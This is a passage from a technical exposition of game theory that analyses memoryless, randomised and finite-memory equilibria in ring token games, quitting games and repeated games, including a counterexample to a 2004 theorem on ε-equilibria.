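| c | b, c, d | reaches e, f or a |
| e | d, e, f | reaches a, b or c |
| b | a, b, c | never reaches d, e or f |
| d | c, d, e | never reaches f, a or b |
| f | e, f, a | never reaches b, c or d |

A deterministic memoryless player always passes the token the same way, so there are $2^6 = 64$ such profiles. None of them is an equilibrium from every state.

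### Why fixed directions fail

Suppose a, c and e all pass the token the same way round, a to b, c to d and e to f. Player b then has to return the token to a, because c would pass it to d, outside b's neighbourhood. For the same reason, d returns it to c and f returns it to e. A token that starts at a therefore goes back and forth between a and b, and a loses. But a would win by passing it to f instead, because f would pass it to e.

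If a, c and e don't all pass the same way, two of them pass to the same neighbour. Rotating or mirroring the ring turns every such case into the one where a and c pass to b, and e passes to f. Player f then has to return the token to e, since a would pass it on to b. Player b wins with either choice, because a and c both return the token. Player d loses with either choice. That leaves the following possibilities:

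| d passes to | b passes to | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| e | a | a, by passing to f, who passes on to e |
| e | c | c, by passing to d, who passes on to e |
| c | a or c | e, by passing to d, who passes on to c |

The argument also works if a, c and e want the token to leave their neighbourhood infinitely often, and b, d and f want it to stay in theirs from some point on.

To extend the result to subgame-perfect equilibria, Alluwaym and colleagues add a seventh player who has the token at the start and can pass it to any of the six. The seventh player's position is safe for b, d and f and is not a target for a, c or e. After the first pass, the game is the original ring game, starting from whoever received the token. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must therefore be an equilibrium from all six positions, and no deterministic memoryless profile is.

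The extra player is necessary. If play always started at b, then d and f would already have lost and e would already have won, so these three would be indifferent. Suppose a and b pass to each other, c passes to b, d passes to c, and f passes to a. Then a can never get the token out, because b and f both return it, and b and c both win. This is a deterministic memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium from b.

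### A coin or a bit

The ring game does have a memoryless equilibrium with randomisation, in which every player passes the token left or right with probability 1/2 each. The token then visits every position with probability 1, so a, c and e win and the others lose. No loser can prevent this alone. If b always returns the token to a, for example, a still passes it on to f half the time. The same holds from every position, so the profile is subgame-perfect.

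The game also has a deterministic equilibrium with one bit of memory, in which everyone passes the token in the direction it is already travelling. If b turns it round, a sends it on to f, so it still leaves b's neighbourhood. Again a, c and e win after every history, and b, d and f cannot stop them.

Random movement can replace memory here because both make sure that the token keeps reaching every position, whatever any single player does. If a player always passes the token to the same neighbour, that neighbour can trap it by returning it. The bit lets a player tell where the token came from, while a player who flips the coin doesn't know this but sooner or later sends the token the other way. The coin takes longer, since a token that starts at a needs four passes on average to leave a's neighbourhood, compared with two under the direction rule.

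### Building an equilibrium state by state

Alluwaym and colleagues prove that every finite turn-based game without chance has a memoryless randomised subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player has a reachability objective, a safety objective, or a certain kind of objective about which states are visited infinitely often. The same equilibrium works from every starting state, and in it every player wins with probability 0 or 1. An objective of the third kind lists sets of states, and the player wins if the set of states visited infinitely often is on the list. For every set on the list, either all its subsets or all its supersets must also be on it.

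The proof is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It settles the states one after another, and marks each settled state with the players who win from there. It applies the following rules until every state is settled:

1. If a player can move to a settled state where that player wins, fix that move.
2. If a move leads to a settled state where the player who makes it loses, and the player has another move, delete it.
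3. If a state has only one move left and it leads to a settled state, fix that move.
4. If none of these rules applies, take a group of unsettled states that the remaining moves cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. Let everyone in the group choose among their remaining moves with equal probability, and settle the whole group.
5. Before settling a group, check whether some player loses under random movement but could win alone against it from part of the group. If so, fix that player's winning moves, delete the alternatives and look for a group again.

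Consider this game with three players who each want to reach a target:

| State | Who moves | Possible moves | Target of |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | nobody | stays in z | player 2 |
| x | player 2 | z, p | – |
| p | player 1 | z, q, r | – |
| q | player 3 | p, x | player 1 |
| r | player 3 | p | player 3 |

At first, z is the only group that play cannot leave, so rule 4 settles it as a win for player 2 alone. Rule 1 then fixes player 2's move from x to z, so x is also a win for player 2 alone. Player 1 would lose by moving from p to z, and player 3 would lose by moving from q to x, so rule 2 deletes both moves. Play can no longer leave p, q and r. By rule 4, player 1 moves from p to q or r with probability 1/2 each. Play visits both q and r with probability 1, so players 1 and 3 win from all three states.

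No player gains by deviating. If rule 1 fixed a player's move, that player already wins with probability 1. A deleted move never becomes worth taking later, because it leads to a state where the player loses, and the algorithm has already ruled out any better plan from there. In a group with random movement, everyone whose target is in the group wins. Any other player with a reachability objective cannot win by staying and loses after every exit.

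Rule 3 matters when a player loses everywhere. If the seventh player in the ring game has an impossible goal, rule 2 deletes five of that player's six moves and rule 3 fixes the last one.

Rule 5 is for players who want to stay somewhere. In the original ring, none of them can do so alone against random neighbours. Suppose b could also hold on to the token. Holding it forever wins for b whatever the others do, so rule 5 fixes this move. Players a and c would then lose by passing to b, so under rule 2 a can pass only to f, and c only to d. Now d can keep the token near home by always passing to c, and f can do the same by always passing to a, so rule 5 fixes these moves too. In the resulting equilibrium, b, d and f win when they start with the token, and a and c lose when they start with it. Fixing such moves early is safe because a player who wins with certainty against neighbours who might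 do anything still wins when those neighbours have fewer moves.

### When randomisation is unnecessary, and when it is not enough

The algorithm randomises even in games that don't need it. In the five-state example, player 1 could always move from p to q. Player 3 would then lose from p but could not prevent it. Always moving from p to r would not work, because player 1 would lose. By randomising, the algorithm avoids having to find out which fixed choices are stable.

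Alluwaym and colleagues prove that a game has a deterministic memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium if play stops moving whenever it reaches any player's target or leaves any player's safe set. In such games, the algorithm can fix an arbitrary move wherever it would have randomised. The ring game doesn't meet this condition, because the token keeps moving after a player's result is settled. It also mixes reachability and safety objectives. It is an open question whether games with only reachability objectives, or only safety objectives, always have a deterministic memoryless equilibrium.

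For more complicated objectives, randomisation may not be enough. Suppose two players take turns forever to show one side of a coin, and only the sides that each shows infinitely often count:

- If both players settle on one side, player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ.
- If only one player settles on a side, that player wins.
- If neither settles, both lose.

A memoryless player either always shows the same side or randomises and shows both sides infinitely often. If both players randomise, either would win by always showing the same side instead. If only one randomises, that player loses but would win by always showing the right side. If neither randomises, the loser would gain by switching sides. So this game has no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even though the game itself has no chance moves.

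### Deterministic strategies with memory

Players with memory don't need to randomise in any of these games. Ummels (2010) proves in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games* that every finite turn-based game without chance has a deterministic finite-memory subgame-perfect equilibrium if the objectives are ω-regular, meaning that a finite automaton can describe them. This covers all the objectives in this section so far, including those of the coin game. If players may use infinite memory, the result extends to nearly every objective mathematicians can define, and to games with infinitely many states.

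The construction prunes the game before it assigns punishments:

1. For each player, find the states from which that player can force a win against all the others together, and a strategy that does so.
2. In those states, delete the player's moves that don't belong to the winning strategy.
3. Since the others now have fewer moves, more states may have become forced wins. Repeat the first two steps until nothing changes.
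4. Let everyone follow the remaining moves. If a player deviates, the others switch to the joint strategy that does best against that player, using only the remaining moves.

Any player who can force a win in the pruned game wins without deviating. If any other player deviates, that player loses because the rest can then prevent a win. The pruning makes the threats credible because nobody has to give up a sure win to punish someone else.

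The players have to remember the last state to recognise a deviation and identify who deviated. For parity objectives, this takes at most (number of players + 1) × (number of states) memory values. In the version of the ring game about what happens infinitely often, the bound is $7 \times 6 = 42$, although two values are enough. For two players with parity objectives, Ummels shows that a deterministic equilibrium needs no memory.

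These results guarantee that some equilibrium exists. An equilibrium with a particular outcome can require memory even where a memoryless one exists, as a later section shows.

### Adding chance

With chance moves, memoryless players can run out of equilibria even when they only want to reach targets. Ummels gives an example with three players in a circle, based on a game from Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues (2009), in *Pure subgame-perfect equilibria in free transition games*. A chance move gives the token to one of the players with probability 1/3 each. Whoever has it can pass it on, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, or end the game. The players' probabilities of winning then depend on who ended it:

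| Who ends the game | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

If nobody ends the game, everyone loses. Each player wants the next player in the ring to end it. This is still a reachability game, because a final chance move can produce the probabilities of 1/3.

Suppose there is a memoryless Nash equilibrium in which player $i$ passes with probability $p_i$. The game looks the same from every position, so we can assume that $p_2$ is the smallest of the three. Then $p_2 < 1$, because otherwise everyone would pass forever and lose, and anyone could gain by ending the game.

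Player 1 can win by always passing, if player 2 ends the game before player 3 does. The probability of this is

$$\frac{1-p_2}{1-p_2p_3} \;\ge\; \frac{1-p_2}{1-p_2^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+p_2} \;>\; \frac12,$$

which is more than the 1/3 that player 1 gets by ending the game. Player 1 therefore always passes, so $p_1 = 1$. Player 3 can then only hope for the 1/3 from ending the game, because if player 2 ends it, player 3 gets nothing. Waiting only risks that, so player 3 ends the game immediately and $p_3 = 0$. Since $p_2$ is the smallest, $p_2 = 0$ too. But player 2 could then get 1 instead of 1/3 by passing to player 3. This is a contradiction, so the game has no memoryless Nash equilibrium, even with randomisation.

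Alluwaym and colleagues' construction fails because of the payoff of 1/3. Their algorithm fixes a move that leads to a certain win and deletes one that leads to a certain loss, but ending the game leads to neither. Moving at random doesn't help. If everyone passes with probability 1/2, a player who has the token wins with probability $10/21 \approx 0.48$, but could win with probability 2/3 by always passing.

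The chance move at the start has a different function. If player 1 always had the token first, there would be a memoryless Nash equilibrium in which player 1 ends the game and the others always pass. Player 1 gets 1/3, and would get nothing by passing forever. This equilibrium relies on an empty threat, since if player 2 received the token, they would rather end the game and get 1/3 than let the token return to player 1 and get 0. With the random start, every player moves first with positive probability, so making such a threat lowers a player's expected payoff.

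The original game of Kuipers and colleagues has no chance moves. The active player can hand the move to anyone or end the game. Whoever ends it gets 2, and the other two players get 1 and 4, always in the same cyclic order. Everyone gets 0 if the game never ends. Kuipers and colleagues prove that this game has no memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium. Payoffs of different sizes can therefore rule out such an equilibrium without chance. In a game where players only win or lose, chance is one way to produce payoffs of different sizes.

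They also give a deterministic equilibrium with memory, which works in Ummels's version too. The players always remember one of them as the scapegoat. In the circle, the rules are:

- The scapegoat and the player before the scapegoat end the game if they have the token.
- The player after the scapegoat passes the token on.
- Anyone who breaks these rules becomes the new scapegoat.

Suppose player 1 is the scapegoat. Player 1 should end the game and get 1/3, because after a pass, player 2 also passes and player 3 ends the game, leaving player 1 with nothing. Player 2 passes and gets 1, the best possible result. Player 3 ends the game and gets 1/3. If player 3 passes instead, player 3 becomes the scapegoat, player 1 passes to player 2, and player 2 ends the game, leaving player 3 with nothing. These rules are optimal after every history and need only three memory values. If player 1 is the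 scapegoat at the start, the players win with probabilities 1/9, 2/3 and 5/9.

The players again need no memory if the game cannot go on forever. Suppose the token gets lost with probability 0.05 at every pass, in which case everyone loses. If each player ends the game with probability about 0.116 at every turn, passing and ending are both worth 1/3, so these strategies form a memoryless subgame-perfect equilibrium. As the risk of losing the token tends to 0, so does the probability of ending the game at each turn. In the limit everyone passes forever, just as the runner in the snowball game hides forever.

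If players rank the possible endings, even a Nash equilibrium from a fixed start may not exist in deterministic memoryless strategies. In *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025) recall a chance-free example with three players and only four positions where somebody moves. Two of the players prefer endless play to two of the three endings. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if every player controls only one position, or if everyone ranks endless play last and there are at most three endings. Two-player games always have one.

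### Two players who want to stay safe

With chance moves, two players are enough to rule out a memoryless equilibrium if they have safety objectives. Hansen and Raskin (2019), in *A Stay-in-a-Set Game without a Stationary Equilibrium*, describe a game in which two players take turns to quit or continue:

| Choice | Both win | Both lose | Play goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 quits | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
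| Player 2 quits | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Player 1 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 continues | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whenever player 2 continues, player 2 also has a 1/4 probability of losing while play goes on. If nobody ever quits, player 1 stays safe forever and wins, and player 2 loses with probability 1.

If player 2 uses a memoryless strategy that never quits, player 1 wins for certain by never quitting. Player 2 then loses and would gain by quitting. If player 2's memoryless strategy instead quits with positive probability, the game ends with probability 1. Player 1 wins with probability 2/3 if player 1 ends it and 1/3 if player 2 does, so player 1 always quits. But then player 2 does better by never quitting, because before play returns to player 2, player 2 wins with probability 6/16 either way but loses with probability 9/16 after quitting and only 7/16 after continuing. So there is no memoryless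 Nash equilibrium.

One shared bit that records whether player 2 has lost solves the problem. Until player 2 loses, player 1 quits with probability 4/7 and player 2 with probability 1/4. Afterwards, both continue forever. Player 2 can no longer change its own result, so continuing is a best reply, and it guarantees player 1 a win. Overall, player 1 wins with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/2. An exact equilibrium needs the bit here, whereas in the hotel example the same kind of bit only improved the equilibrium.

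Near-equilibria don't need the bit of memory. If player 1 always quits and player 2 quits with a small probability, neither can gain much by deviating. Hansen and Raskin left open whether a turn-based game with chance always has a memoryless Nash equilibrium when there are two players and both want to reach targets.

### When subgame perfection fails altogether

Ummels proves that games with chance moves still have deterministic finite-memory Nash equilibria for all ω-regular objectives. However, they may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if players can randomise and remember the whole history of play. Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille found an example in 2003, in which two players take turns to pass or end the game. If player 1 ends it, player 1 wins with probability 1/2 and player 2 loses. If player 2 ends it, player 1 wins for certain and player 2 wins with probability 1/2. If nobody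 ends it, only player 2 wins.

Suppose that at some point player 1 will pass forever with probability above 1/2. Player 2 then does best by always passing, which wins more often than ending the game. This leaves player 1 with less than 1/4, but player 1 could get 1/2 by ending the game immediately.

Now suppose that this probability never rises above 1/2. Then there are infinitely many turns at which player 1 may end the game. Player 2 has to end it just before each of them, because passing is worth less than 1/2 at that point. Player 1 is therefore certain to win by waiting and should not end the game at any of these turns. So neither case allows a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

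The difficulty disappears if players may gain a small amount by deviating. If player 1 passes with probability 0.98 at every turn and player 2 always ends the game, player 1 wins with probability 0.99 and can gain only 0.01 by deviating, while player 2 can gain nothing. This memoryless profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.01.

*Subgame Perfection in Positive Recursive Games with Perfect Information* proves that turn-based games with any number of players have deterministic subgame-perfect ε-equilibria for every ε > 0 if infinite plays give payoff 0 and all terminal payoffs are nonnegative. If there are no chance moves, they also have exact ones. These games include those with reachability objectives whose targets end the game. Ummels lists as an open problem whether such reachability games always have an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium when they include chance moves.

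## Three players who can quit: an equilibrium that has to keep time

In the ring games, a token showed whose turn it was. Without a token, players who all decide at the same time may need a clock to agree on whose turn it is, even though the game has no deadline.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997), in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games*, study a game for three players in a circle. In each round, every player either continues or quits. The game ends in the first round in which somebody quits, and if nobody ever does, everyone gets 0. Thuijsman, in *Recursive Games*, gives the payoffs:

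| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players are arranged in a circle, with player 3 before player 1. A player who quits gets 1, or 0 if the player before them quits in the same round. A player who continues gets 3 if only the player before them quits, 0 if only the player after them quits, and 1 if both do. Each player therefore wants the player before them to quit alone.

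While the game is going on, every player has continued in every round. As Thuijsman points out, the players can therefore base their choices only on the number of rounds played, so step-dependent strategies are as general here as strategies that use the full history.

### Taking turns

In one equilibrium, player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, player 2 does the same in rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on, and player 3 in rounds 3, 6, 9 and so on. Otherwise, everyone continues.

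Player 1 ends the game with probability 4/7, player 2 with probability 2/7 and player 3 with probability 1/7, because each of them is half as likely to end it as the player before. The expected payoffs are therefore

$$\tfrac47(1,3,0) + \tfrac27(0,1,3) + \tfrac17(3,0,1) = (1,2,1).$$

If player 1 continues in round 1, player 2 is in the position that player 1 was in, so the expected payoffs become (1, 1, 2). The players can therefore compare their options in round 1:

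| | Payoff from continuing | Payoff from quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | $\frac12\cdot 3 + \frac12\cdot 1 = 2$ | $\frac12\cdot 0 + \frac12\cdot 1 = \frac12$ |
| Player 3 | $\frac12\cdot 0 + \frac12\cdot 2 = 1$ | 1 |

Player 1 is willing to randomise, player 2 strictly prefers to continue, and player 3 has nothing to gain by quitting. The other rounds are the same with the roles shifted, so no player can gain by deviating once. Longer deviations don't help either, because even if one player never quits, the other two each quit with probability 1/2 once every three rounds, so the probability that play lasts another $3k$ rounds is at most $(1/4)^k$. The profile is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The players only need to track the round number modulo 3, so three memory values are enough.

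Player 1 is willing to quit in round 1 because player 2 comes next, and player 1 gets nothing if player 2 quits. After round 1, player 2 faces the same risk from player 3.

The players can also take longer turns. If each turn lasts ten rounds and the player whose turn it is quits with probability about 0.067 in each round, that player still quits with probability 1/2 during the turn. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, with a clock that counts to 30.

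### Why the players can't use fixed probabilities

No combination of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium, however much the players remember. If nobody ever quits, any player can gain 1 by quitting. If player 1 quits alone, player 3 can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by quitting in the same round. If players 1 and 2 quit together, player 2 can get 3 instead of 0 by continuing. If all three quit, any player can get 1 instead of 0 by continuing. The remaining cases follow by symmetry.

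Now suppose that the players have no clock and quit with fixed probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ in every round. Start with probabilities so small that two players almost never quit together. If player 1 always continues, player 3 ends the game with probability $c/(b+c)$, so player 1 expects $3c/(b+c)$. Quitting gives player 1 about 1. Player 1 is therefore indifferent only if $b = 2c$. In the same way, player 2 is indifferent only if $c = 2a$, and player 3 only if $a = 2b$. Together, these conditions give

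$$a = 2b = 4c = 8a,$$

so all three probabilities have to be 0. But if nobody ever quits, everyone wants to.

Allowing larger probabilities or players who are not indifferent doesn't produce a memoryless equilibrium. Suppose one existed. At least one probability would be positive, and by symmetry we can assume that $c$ is the largest.

1. Since $c \ge b$, player 3 is at least as likely as player 2 to end the game alone. If player 1 always continues, they therefore expect at least 1. If player 1 quits, they expect only $1-c$. So player 1 never quits, and $a = 0$.
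2. If player 2 continues, only player 3 can end the game, which gives player 2 nothing. Quitting gives player 2 a payoff of 1. So $b = 1$.
3. Since $c \ge b$, player 3 always quits too. But player 3 then gets 0 and would get 3 by continuing, which is a contradiction.

The argument also rules out approximate equilibria. Suppose that no player could gain more than 0.03 by changing strategy. In the first step, continuing is better than quitting by at least 1/2, so the probability that player 1 is among those who end the game is at most 0.06. Players 2 and 3 would then each have to quit with probability at least 0.86 in every round. But then player 3 could gain more than 1 by always continuing. So the game has no memoryless ε-equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 0.03$ or less.

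### A counterexample to a theorem from 2004

Dividing all the payoffs by 3 turns them into probabilities of reaching a target. For example, if player 1 quits alone, a chance move leads with probability 1/3 to a state that is a target for players 1 and 2, and with probability 2/3 to a state that is a target for player 2 only. Player 1 then succeeds with probability 1/3, player 2 succeeds for certain and player 3 fails. The other rows work the same way, and a player who never reaches a target gets 0, as before. In the cyclic equilibrium, the players succeed with probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. No memoryless profile is an ε-equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

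This contradicts a theorem in *On Nash equilibria in stochastic games* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński, 2004), which says that if every player wants to visit a target set, there is a memoryless ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. The theorem covers games with any number of players on a finite graph, where the players choose simultaneously and their choices determine the probabilities of the next state. The rescaled quitting game meets these conditions, and the definition of an ε-equilibrium is the same in both cases, so the theorem is false for three players. It is also false for any larger number, since one can add players who have no choices.

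There seems to be no published correction, and in 2026 Alluwaym and colleagues still cited the theorem as established. Ummels found a mistake in the same authors' proof of a different result, that turn-based games have deterministic Nash equilibria. The proof assumed that if all players use optimal strategies, adding threats gives an equilibrium with the same payoffs. In Ummels's counterexample, player 1 can end the game with payoffs (0, 0) or let player 2 choose between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Player 2 can't guarantee more than 0 from the start, so even choosing (1, 0) counts as optimal, but in an equilibrium player 2 has to choose (1, 1). Ummels repaired the proof.

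The turn-based ring game in which a player who ends the game wins with probability 1/3 also has no memoryless ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough, so simultaneous moves are not what rules out memoryless strategies in the quitting game. In both games, small probabilities of ending the game lead to a loop in which each player's probability has to be twice another's.

An algorithm that looks for memoryless ε-equilibria therefore can't assume that one exists. Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, avoid this problem for turn-based games. If an exact memoryless equilibrium meets given bounds on each player's payoff, their algorithm finds a memoryless ε-equilibrium that meets those bounds to within ε. If only an approximate one exists, the algorithm may give any answer.

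The algorithm guesses the players' probabilities and then checks how much each player could gain by deviating. It writes the probabilities as floating-point numbers, which store a few leading digits and an exponent, because an exact equilibrium may need doubly exponentially small probabilities, as Asadi and colleagues show with an example that has only five players. Even deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists, under the same promise, is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every game.

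### What a small risk of stopping changes

Suppose that after every round in which everyone continues, a power cut ends the game with probability $\lambda$, and everyone gets 0. This is now a stopping game, so it has a memoryless equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, every player quits with the same probability $x$ in each round. Quitting gives a player $1-x$, since the player before them continues with that probability. For the players to be indifferent, continuing has to be worth the same:

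$$1-x = 3x(1-x) + x^2 + (1-\lambda)(1-x)^3.$$

The first two terms on the right are the player's payoff if one or both of the others quit, and the last is the value of playing on.

| Risk of a power cut per round | Each player quits with probability | A power cut ends the game | Each player's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.074 | 28% of the time | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.0096 | 25% of the time | 0.99 |
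| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 25% of the time | 1.00 |

As power cuts become rarer, the players quit less often, so a power cut still ends the game about a quarter of the time. The players are indifferent between quitting and continuing only because of this risk.

Without power cuts, the same strategies are no longer close to an equilibrium. If everyone quits with probability 0.001, each player expects about 1.33, but a player who never quits expects about 1.50. This gap does not close as $x$ gets smaller. A proof of the 2004 theorem therefore cannot just add a small risk of stopping, take a memoryless equilibrium of the resulting game and let the risk tend to 0, because the last step fails in the quitting game. In the snowball game, the runner's probability of running also tended to 0, but the runner could still get close to the value by running with a small fixed probability.

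The clock doesn't have this problem. If the players take turns as before, a power cut ends the game with probability at most $\lambda$, so the risk lowers each player's expected payoff by at most $3\lambda$. Power cuts can only make deviating less profitable. Taking turns is therefore still a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 3\lambda$.

### Two players

Quitting games with only two players always have memoryless ε-equilibria. Thuijsman reports a more general theorem by the same three mathematicians. If a two-player game has a single open state and the players receive their payoffs when the game ends, it has a memoryless ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0, even when the players have many actions and some payoffs are negative.

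With more than one open state, this is no longer true. In Thuijsman's example, player 1 can end the game with payoffs (2, 1) or take a gamble. The gamble ends the game with payoffs (3, −1) half the time, and otherwise player 2 moves. Player 2 can hand the move back to player 1 or keep it. If player 2 keeps it forever, both get 0.

If player 2 hands the move back with positive probability each time, player 1 does best to keep gambling until the game ends with a payoff of 3. But player 2 would then get −1 and does better by holding on forever. If player 2 always holds on, the gamble is worth 1.5 to player 1, who does better by taking the 2 immediately. But then, if play starts with player 2, they would get 1 instead of 0 by handing the move over. So no memoryless profile is an ε-equilibrium from every state if ε is small.

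Player 2 prefers endless play to one of the possible endings, so this is not a reachability game. It does not settle whether the 2004 theorem holds for two-player games with several open states.

### If players may use any memory

Once players may use unlimited memory and randomisation, the question is whether every finite stochastic game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε above 0. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, calls a version of this question a "foundational open problem". His version asks for long-run average payoffs that the players can approach with a single profile, which has to be an approximate equilibrium for every sufficiently long deadline. When Solan, in *Uniform Equilibrium*, surveyed this problem in 2003, nobody had found a counterexample. The following is known:

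| Finite game without a deadline | Is there always an ε-equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Two players | yes (Nicolas Vieille, 2000) |
| Turn-based, any number of players | yes (Frank Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan, 1997) |
| Three players, one open state | yes (Eilon Solan, 1999) |
| Four or more players, one open state, simultaneous moves | unknown |
| Three or more players, several open states, simultaneous moves | unknown in general |

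Since the 2004 theorem is false, the last two rows appear to include reachability games. A player in a reachability game gets 0, the lowest possible payoff, if play never ends, but no result in the table gives a general proof based on this advantage.

According to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017), Solan's proof shows that every three-player quitting game has, for every ε above 0, either a memoryless ε-equilibrium or one in which at most one player may quit in each round. The cyclic equilibrium has the second form. In 2002, Solan and Vieille found a four-player quitting game that has ε-equilibria, but none of either form once ε is small enough. This rules out the obvious ways of extending the proof to four players. *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018) lists the case of more than three players as open, even when each player has several ways to continue.

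A shared source of randomness makes the problem easier. Suppose all the players see the same random number in every round before they choose. An ε-equilibrium of this larger game is called a sunspot ε-equilibrium, after the idea that people might coordinate on something as irrelevant as sunspots. Every quitting game has one, for any number of players. In the main part of the construction, the past signals determine which player may quit in the current round and with what small probability, while everyone else continues. The signals replace the fixed order of the three-player clock. According to Neyman, every finite stochastic game has an ε-equilibrium if a mediator may send the players private recommendations during the game.

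*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) shows that the signals can come from inside the game. It studies stopping games, which are quitting games whose payoffs may depend on the round and on random events that all players observe. It proves that an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players if future events always contain enough randomness to imitate the public signals. A fair coin toss in each round is enough, even if it doesn't affect the payoffs. The result therefore covers a four-player quitting game in which all players see a coin tossed each round, but the same game without the coin remains unsolved.

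They also prove that every three-player game of this kind has an ε-equilibrium, with no condition on the random events. Whether this holds for four players is unknown. If the game had a deadline, backward induction would prove that an equilibrium exists for any number of players, so the difficulty comes entirely from the infinite horizon.

The game's separate rounds also matter. If players may quit at any moment in continuous time, a three-player game may have no ε-equilibrium, even when the payoffs never change. Simon and colleagues cite a 2005 example by Rida Laraki, Solan and Vieille. Two-player games in continuous time always have an ε-equilibrium under mild conditions on how the payoffs and the players' information change.

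Finding the equilibria is a separate problem from proving that they exist. *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) characterises some of the payoffs that subgame-perfect ε-equilibria of quitting games can achieve. It adapts a recursive method that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published in 1990, and describes a strategy profile by how the probability that each player has ended the game grows over time.

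## A two-round game with punishment: the best equilibrium against any equilibrium

In the quitting game, the players only had the number of rounds to remember, because everyone had continued in every earlier round. When earlier choices can differ, players who remember them can sometimes reach an equilibrium with higher payoffs than any equilibrium based on a step counter.

Two players play this single-round game twice and add up their rewards. Each cell gives player 1's reward and then player 2's.

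| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays P | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has only one state, so the state does not show what happened in the first round.

A single round has three equilibria: both players play D and get 3 each, both play P and get 1 each, or each plays D with probability 1/4 and P with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3/4. Neither player uses C in any of them, because D earns more than C unless the other player is certain to play P, in which case P earns more than both C and D.

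Backward induction with the welfare rule selects (D, D) in the second round. This adds 3 to every payoff in the first round, which changes nobody's incentives, so the rule selects (D, D) again and each player earns 6 in total.

### What remembering the first round adds

Suppose instead that both players play C in the first round. In the second round, both play D if both played C, and otherwise both play P. Each player gets $4 + 3 = 7$, while a player who switches to D in the first round gets $5 + 1 = 6$. The players play a single-round equilibrium in the second round whatever happened in the first, so the profile is subgame-perfect.

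This equilibrium gives the two players 14 in total, the most that any subgame-perfect equilibrium can give. The second round has to be an equilibrium, which is worth at most 6 in total, and no outcome of the first round is worth more than 8. If the players' strategies depend only on the state and the step, they can't get more than 12. The second round then doesn't depend on the first, so the first round also has to be an equilibrium by itself, and each round is worth at most 6. Such strategies are therefore enough for some subgame-perfect equilibrium, but not for the best one.

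The gap grows with the number of rounds. With $k$ rounds, both players can play C in every round except the last, where they play D, and switch to P for good if anybody deviates. Each earns $4(k-1)+3$, which is 39 for ten rounds, compared with 30 from always playing D. This takes $k+1$ memory values, one for each round while nobody has deviated and one for the punishment.

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna proved a general result of this kind in 1985. It covers two-player games that repeat a single round a fixed number of times, where each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the single round. With enough rounds, subgame-perfect equilibria can bring the average rewards arbitrarily close to any achievable pair that gives each player more than the opponent can hold them to. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further condition on the set of achievable payoffs.

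The opponent can hold a player to 1 by always playing P, so the theorem also covers unequal splits. For example, the players can repeat a block of five rounds in which player 1 plays D against C twice and then both play C three times. Player 1 averages 4.4 and player 2 averages 2.4. If a round of (D, D) follows the last block, and any deviation leads to (P, P) until the end, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for any number of blocks.

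The players need a second equilibrium to threaten each other with. The last month of the public good game had only one equilibrium, so the players had no credible punishment and cooperation unravelled.

### Two readings of "welfare-optimal"

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the social-welfare-optimal equilibrium, the one with the largest sum of payoffs, only for a single round. They do not separately define the subgame-perfect version for stochastic games that their algorithm is supposed to find.

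Their introduction describes these equilibria as maximising the sum of the players' objectives. The natural reading is that the algorithm should return the largest sum among all subgame-perfect equilibria. Their strategies may depend on the whole history, so the punishing profile counts, and the answer for the two-round game is 14. Their correctness proof supports a weaker reading, in which the result is subgame-perfect and the algorithm chose the best equilibrium of each single-round game, given the values it had already fixed for later steps. On this reading the answer is 12. A user who asks whether some equilibrium has a sum of at least 13 would then be told "no", although the punishing profile has a sum of 14.

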